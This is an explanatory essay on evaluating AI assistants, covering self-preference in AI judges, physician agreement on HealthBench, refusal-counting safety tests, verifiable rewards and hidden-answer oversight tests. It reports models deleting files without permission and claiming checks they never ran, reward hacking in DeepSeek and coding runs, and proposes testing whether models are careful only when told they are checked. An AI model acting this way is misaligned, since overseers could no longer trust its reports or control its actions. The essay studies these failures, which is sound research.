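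Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own replies, is the most awkward bias for a developer who uses one model to check another from the same family. Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do. But a strong model may prefer its own replies because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, note that earlier studies couldn't separate bias from quality because they relied mainly on subjective tasks.

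One solution is to compare how a judge rates its own answer with how other judges rate it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did. Two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers in the panel and ranked them low, but not as low as the other judges did. The result can depend on whether points or rankings are compared. A GPT model called Terra gave its own answers fewer points than other judges gave them, apparently because it was a strict marker, but it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

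*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because the question was too hard for it, so researchers should check whether it would prefer a wrong answer from a model of similar ability just as often, and count only the excess as self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having judges score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made a selection. Labels alone brought it back, since judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered the rest, regardless of who had made them.

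Hiding the labels won't help if a judge recognises its own style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing to some extent, and that training a model to do this better increased its self-preference. Detailed criteria don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found it in rubric scores, and on medical conversations the bias grew with the length of the reply.

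Shared mistakes are a more serious safety problem than a model's preference for its own answers. A forum post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that a judge asked to mark an answer in effect answers the question itself and compares the two. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second copy will often approve the first one's errors. If the assistant believes that a dangerous tablet is harmless, a judge that is a copy of it will believe the same.

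### What physicians agree on

Expert-written rubrics draw on knowledge that ordinary voters lack. For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a rival test. Some criteria carry negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and an AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets.

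To check that judge, physicians marked whether replies met particular criteria, covering 29,511 pairs of reply and criterion, usually with two physicians per pair. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Physicians considered the criteria met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.37, no better than that of Sparrow's raters on whether a conversation was harmful in general.

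OpenAI compares GPT-4.1 with the physicians using macro-F1, which *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) defines as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each F1 score combines the share of true cases a grader finds with the share of its claimed cases that are correct. Because the two scores count equally, a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, despite being right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme.

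An AI judge that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other still reproduces their disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore looked for the causes of those disagreements. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case.

In a separate group decision, physicians had labelled each prompt by whether information was missing or medicine had no clear answer. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was unclear and 13.2% where neither applied. Experts can evidently agree on how an assistant should handle a medical question that has no clear answer. This is encouraging for evaluating advice without settling what the right choice is, although the labels explained only about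 3% of the variation.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement is principled. No physician marked the same case twice, so some of it may come from lapses that the physician would correct on a second reading.

Physicians also agreed more about clearly good and clearly bad replies than about borderline ones. That would suit a safety test, which mainly has to catch clearly bad replies. But the researchers defined a reply's quality by the same verdicts, so part of this result is automatic.

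Even perfect agreement would not show that a test is valid. *GAPS* (2025), which presents another rival test, objects that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to medical evidence, so a reply may score well without following medical guidelines. Developers have also begun to train on the test's contents. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones for use as training rewards. A model trained on these should score higher on HealthBench, but the higher score will be weaker evidence that its medical advice has improved. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-trained models, scores rose while replies got worse.

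### Safety tests that reward silence

A simple safety test gives an assistant a list of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. The test takes little work and its scores are highly repeatable, but an assistant that refuses everything gets full marks. Suppose the list includes questions about overdoses, and a user writes: "My mother may have taken her blood-pressure tablets twice today. How many would be dangerous?"

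| Reply | Test that looks for refusals | Test that grades the content |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Safe | Adds no danger, but leaves out urgent advice |
| "I'm sorry to hear that. An extra dose never matters, so just carry on." | Safe, if the test searches for "I'm sorry" | Dangerous |
| Tells her to call a poison line or doctor now, give no more tablets until then, and watch for fainting | Unsafe, because it answered | Good |

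The refusal test can't distinguish a careful assistant from one that refuses everything. Developers can add harmless requests and count how many the assistant wrongly refuses, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, so that an assistant that refuses everything fails half the test. But someone must still label each request as safe or unsafe in advance. The daughter's question can't be labeled this way because its danger depends on how the assistant answers.

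Grading the content fixes this. HealthBench can add points for sending someone to emergency care and deduct them for false reassurance. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied its criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of those criteria described content to avoid. However, such a test relies on a judge, so the judge's weaknesses affect the score. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of HealthBench's emergency referral cases. Developers are choosing between a reliable score that measures the wrong thing and a less reliable one that measures something closer to safety. The second is more useful, provided they report how often its judges disagree.

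Some tests now examine actions as well as words. Arena's Alignment Index of October 2026 compares 27 models on 90,000 sessions of work for real users. It counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished work. Arena says that even leading models deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never performed. An agent that did nothing would commit none of these faults, so developers have to read the index alongside some measure of usefulness.

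### When the instruments conflict

Arena's fact-checking is one way to combine measures that give conflicting results. Software extracts the claims that can be checked online from two replies, and AI agents with search tools estimate the probability that each claim is true. The reply with the higher average wins the factual comparison. A reply with no such claims never loses, because it ties with a reply whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false.

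Votes counterbalance this, because people dislike uninformative replies. Arena fits a single rating to both votes and factual comparisons, with a default weight of 25% on facts, and offers the combined ranking as an option. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on facts increases. The evidence can't determine the right weight, since that depends on how much accuracy someone would give up for a more helpful reply. The factual comparison also excludes claims such as "the current president is doing a good job", so it would cover the amount of the carer's allowance but not the advice to give up a job.

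A weighted average suits a ranking better than a safety decision, because a model's popularity can make up for a poor factual score, just as a Sparrow reply could be liked enough to make up for a broken rule. To catch serious failures, developers can instead investigate whenever any single instrument shows a problem. OpenAI's promise to let testers' warnings block a launch moves toward this approach.

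### Whether several poor measures are enough

Optimists about evaluation argue that the instruments don't have to be good if they fail in different ways. If four instruments each miss 40% of serious failures, and their misses are independent, all four will miss the same failure only 0.4⁴ of the time, or about 2.6%. This doesn't require an agreed definition of success, only enough agreement to recognise a disaster once an instrument has flagged it. But using more instruments also produces more false alarms. If each instrument independently flags 10% of sound models by mistake, about 34% of sound models will be flagged by at least one of the four.

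Sceptics reply that the misses aren't independent. If none of the four instruments can detect 30% of serious failures, and each misses one in seven of the rest, each still misses 40% overall. A developer who tested them one at a time couldn't distinguish this case from one in which the misses were independent.

| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that one instrument misses | 40% | 40% |
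| Failures that all four miss | 2.6% | 30% |
| How often two instruments agree about a failure | 52% | 83% |

The last row shows that the instruments agree more often when they share a blind spot, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of validity will be more confident in the worse situation.

Counting overlaps can't reveal the blind spot either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times, and a developer could try the same with failures. Suppose there are 100 serious failures and each of two instruments finds 60. If their misses are independent, they have 36 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. If they share the blind spot, they have about 51 in common and the estimate is 70, because neither instrument can detect the other 30.

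The evidence partly supports each side. Votes and fact checks are only weakly related, so using both can reveal problems that one alone would miss. But Arena's automatic voter was trained on the same votes it now replaces, developers train on criteria from their tests, and AI judges tend to grade leniently the mistakes they would make themselves.

Developers could learn more by planting failures. They could train some models to give subtly dangerous advice, run all four instruments without telling the evaluators which models these were, and measure the share of failures that all four missed. A share near the product of the individual miss rates would support the optimists, while a much higher share would support the sceptics. However, people can plant only the failures they have thought of. Failures discovered after release aren't limited in this way, so developers should also publish, for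 each one, whether any instrument had given a warning.

The optimists are probably right about failures like the advice on the tablets, which a pharmacist, a good rubric or a fact check could each catch. Their case is weaker when harm builds up slowly. Votes, AI judges, rubrics and ordinary safety tests all assess a reply or a conversation soon afterwards, so all four could miss the harm if an assistant made thousands of daughters slightly more likely to give up their jobs and many later regretted it. To find out, someone would have to ask the daughters a year or two later and compare them with others who had used a different assistant.

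## Whether results on checkable questions carry over to open-ended ones

Mathematics problems can be marked without a two-year wait, which makes them attractive both for training assistants and for testing ways to supervise them. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. Most tests of debate and similar methods also use questions whose answers the experimenters know. These results help with the daughter's question only if what works on checkable tasks also works on open-ended ones.

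### How briefly DeepSeek used preferences

Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek explained their preference for verifiable rewards in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). To train R1-Zero, they started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power.

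R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing. For its successor, R1, the team added examples of good conversation and used reward models for general requests. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with this signal "may lead to reward hacking". In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

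Even these preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than directly from people. That model compared replies and produced 66,000 labelled pairs. A separate safety reward model learned from replies labelled safe or unsafe, covering 106,000 prompts, so it could learn the boundary between safe and unsafe replies as well as which of two replies was better.

Scores from intermediate versions of R1 suggest that training on reasoning did little for open-ended replies. One stage of this training raised the mathematics score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests in which AI judges compare open-ended replies, the model gained 5.7 points (AlpacaEval) and lost 3.8 (Arena-Hard). The final stage raised the mathematics score by only 1.7 points, while AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%. However, the DeepSeek model that labelled the preference pairs had used Arena-Hard's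 prompt format, so R1's training closely resembled that test.

### Changing the questions and the reward separately

DeepSeek changed the training questions and the reward at the same time, so we can't tell from its scores which change mattered. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model, each on 5,000 prompts, with the same training algorithm.

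| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics with answer check, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

(All scores are percentages.)

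Training on mathematics clearly improved open-ended replies, although part of the gain may come from a base model learning to give a usable answer at all. The improvement then levelled off. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Training on chat carried over better, since the resulting model nearly matched the mathematics-trained model at mathematics.

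The comparison favours the reward model, because the AI judges in these tests also measure which reply is more likeable. With a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two models ranked in the same order, but the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. Neither test measures safety, and the models received no safety training.

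Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that the training method matters as much as the subject. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests of conversation, instruction-following, common sense and factual reliability from 45.7% to 53.2%. More than half of that gain came from the conversation test, and instruction-following barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, lowered the average to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on the style of the solutions. But all four tests have answer keys, so the results show carry-over only between checkable tasks.

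### Mixing checks with other rewards

Developers can combine rewards. In the fourth row of the table, the answer check slightly improved performance on mathematics, and the chat prompts recovered much of the open-ended score. The order also matters when developers apply the rewards one after the other. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat model further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%.

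*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) tries to make open-ended replies partly checkable by comparing them with reference texts, with separate rewards for content and style. A model trained only on mathematics averaged 22.6 on open-ended tests, while one with mixed training averaged 30.7 on those tests and 51.9 on mathematics. Comparison with a reference text makes sense for a summary or an explanation, where good versions have a lot in common. But a reference reply to the daughter would have to recommend moving in, recommend a care home or leave the choice to her, and the reward would then favour replies that did the same.

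Other methods use verifiable rewards but check replies against labels that are themselves opinions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train one model to write rubrics and another to judge replies with them. Both earn a reward when the verdict matches a recorded preference. Rubrics trained this way can explain people's preferences but can't correct them. *AlphaAlign* (2025) similarly labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, then uses a program to check whether the assistant's choice to refuse or answer matches the label. That reward has the same weakness as a test that counts refusals.

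### Factual reliability and safety

Ordinary training on checkable questions rewards guessing. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing scores higher on average even when the model has only a 1% chance of being right. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a missing number. One model with 7 billion parameters replied "I don't know" to 30% of these problems before training and to 8% afterwards.

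They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and c the model's chance of getting it right if it is answerable. "I don't know" is then the better choice when:

u > (1 − u) × c

If u is 0.2, a model with a 0.5 chance of solving the problem should answer, since 0.4 is more than 0.2. With a 0.1 chance, it should say "I don't know". The model still gets no reward for admitting ignorance of something that people know.

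After this training, the same model said "I don't know" to 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. After ordinary training, it had done so for only 9% of the factual questions. This is the best evidence here that a habit learned on checkable problems can spread to other subjects. But Shi and colleagues tested whether the model still answered answerable questions only on school mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would also have scored close to 99%.

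Findings on hallucination, the tendency to state plausible falsehoods, are mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one study in which supervised fine-tuning followed by verifiable rewards reduced hallucination, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it even after fine-tuning. R1's reasoning stage raised accuracy on short factual questions from 17.8% to 28.2%, still below R1-Zero's 30.3%, though R1-Zero is a separate model trained without supervised fine-tuning. Longer reasoning can also introduce mistakes. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) studies questions that a model answers correctly when it responds immediately but gets wrong after reasoning at length.

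One likely cause is that most verifiable rewards check only the final answer, so a model can get full reward for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also penalises unsupported steps, and reports fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy. This works where someone can tell which steps are supported. In the daughter's case, someone can tell whether the claim about the carer's allowance is supported, but not whether the step from "your mother may fall again" to "you should move in" is.

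*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards left measures of harmfulness essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning made models more harmful. It attributes the difference to the rewards being verifiable. That may be wrong, because Huan and colleagues fine-tuned models only on solutions with verified answers, and the models' other abilities still collapsed. They found that reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs much less than fine-tuning does, which could also explain why reinforcement learning preserves safety training.

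Mathematics training left harmfulness unchanged, which is good news, but that does not mean the training made models more careful about harm. Guo and colleagues also warn that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable when someone gets past the safeguards. A more capable model can therefore do more harm at the same rate of failure.

### Testing oversight with hidden answers

Researchers test oversight by checking the supervisor's verdicts against an answer key. They choose questions that experts can answer and ordinary people can't, then ask ordinary people to answer them without seeing the key, using a method such as debate to get help from a model. This design is often called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. For example, if a method helps people with no medical training reach the same answers as a pharmacist,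 it might one day help pharmacists answer questions that no one can answer yet.

A test of whether a method helps people answer questions must compare their accuracy using the method with both their accuracy alone and the model's accuracy alone. Suppose people are right 50% of the time alone and 72% with the method, while the model alone is right 80% of the time. The method has helped, but people would have done better by copying the model's answers. The model must therefore sometimes argue for a wrong answer, or people can score well just by trusting it. Debate experiments do this by assigning one side a wrong answer, which is possible only because the experimenters know the correct answer.

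The results can also be useful in training. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 2,728 image-based examples and separated the errors people notice from those they tend to miss. They then penalised a model more for wrong answers to questions people found hard to verify. This raised accuracy on those questions by 5.78 to 9.72 percentage points compared with training for accuracy alone.

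How much a hidden-answer test shows about the daughter's question depends on which of the four obstacles is in the way.

The test works well for claims that are true but hard to check. Researchers can ask a pharmacist about the mother's tablets, hide the answer, and see whether debate leads laypeople to it. They still have to assume that a method that closes the gap between a layperson and a pharmacist would also close the one between a pharmacist and a much more capable model. Varying the expertise of the judges would show whether the method gets worse as the gap grows.

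When the outcome isn't known yet, researchers can use old cases. They could describe families who faced this choice five years ago, hide what happened, and ask judges to predict whether the mother fell again. The model must not have had access to the outcomes. Because the records show only what happened under the option each family chose, researchers can learn whether a method improves predictions, but not whether a family would have been better off with the other option.

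When goods conflict, researchers have no correct answer to hide from the judge. They can still test whether the judge understands what would be lost by choosing each option, and whether the verdict stays the same when the two models swap sides. If the verdict changes, it depends too much on persuasion. A consistent verdict could still be bad, for instance because both models left out the same consideration.

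When people disagree, an answer key only records whose view the researchers adopted. Researchers could instead ask each person for a judgement after a week of reading and reflection, then test whether a short debate leads another judge, who hasn't seen that judgement, to predict it. This would show how well debate represents that person's considered view, but it can't settle which view is right when two people's considered views conflict.

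### Why care might or might not be general

Those who expect results to carry over can argue that careful reasoning is much the same skill in every subject. R1-Zero learned to reconsider its steps without anyone showing it how, and a model that detects a missing number in a word problem might also detect that the daughter hasn't mentioned her savings. The results on unanswerable questions fit this view, as does the replication by Chandna and colleagues, in which preference training made answers more accurate. On this view, developers should train honesty wherever they can check it and expect at least some of it to carry over to open-ended questions.

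Sceptics can reply that training never requires what a model learns on checkable questions to carry over to open-ended ones. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the mathematics prompts asked for the final answer in a box and the chat prompts did not, so a model could tell them apart. With mixed rewards, a model scores highest by being right when a program checks the answer and likeable when a reward model does. It would lose nothing by learning these as two separate habits. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass the simple tests that determined its reward while still failing others. There is also some evidence that the learning is shallow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training with verifiable rewards changed a model's outputs but not how it represented reasoning errors internally, though the paper studied only arithmetic.

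The sceptics seem right about the incentives, but incentives don't determine what a model learns. A single habit of checking facts may be easier to learn than separate habits for checkable and open-ended questions, and it lowers reward only slightly if users also dislike errors. It lowers reward more when the truth is unwelcome, as when the daughter hopes to hear that the carer's allowance will replace her salary.

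### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could put the same facts into two kinds of message. One would be a quiz question, such as "How much is the carer's allowance?" The other would be a request like the daughter's, in which good advice depends on the amount and the user hints at a figure that is too high. Experts would write the answer key, and the developers training the models would never see it. None of the test facts would appear in training, so a model could not memorise them.

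One copy of a model would train only on advice, with a reward model. A second would get the same training plus quiz questions with an automatic check. The share of replies with factual errors might then look like this:

| | Advice training only | With quiz checks, if care is general | With quiz checks, if care depends on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in quiz answers | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in advice | 40% | 20% | 40% |

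(The figures are invented.)

The two hypotheses differ only in the second row, but most published scores resemble the first row.

A further version would test whether the model's accuracy depends on being told that its reply will be checked. During training, a random half of the advice requests would include the sentence "A pharmacist will review this reply", and the researchers would check the facts only in replies to those requests. Afterwards, they would send each new request both with and without the sentence. If the model is careful in general, it should make about as many errors either way. If it makes more errors without the sentence, it has learned to be more careful when told of a check, and its results on checkable questions would be a poor guide to the advice it gives the daughter.

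Both versions measure facts, so they directly address only the first of the four obstacles. The researchers could extend them a little by separately asking the daughter and her brother which drawbacks any honest adviser would have to mention. Drawbacks on both lists could serve as a rough answer key, even though the siblings disagree about what she should do.
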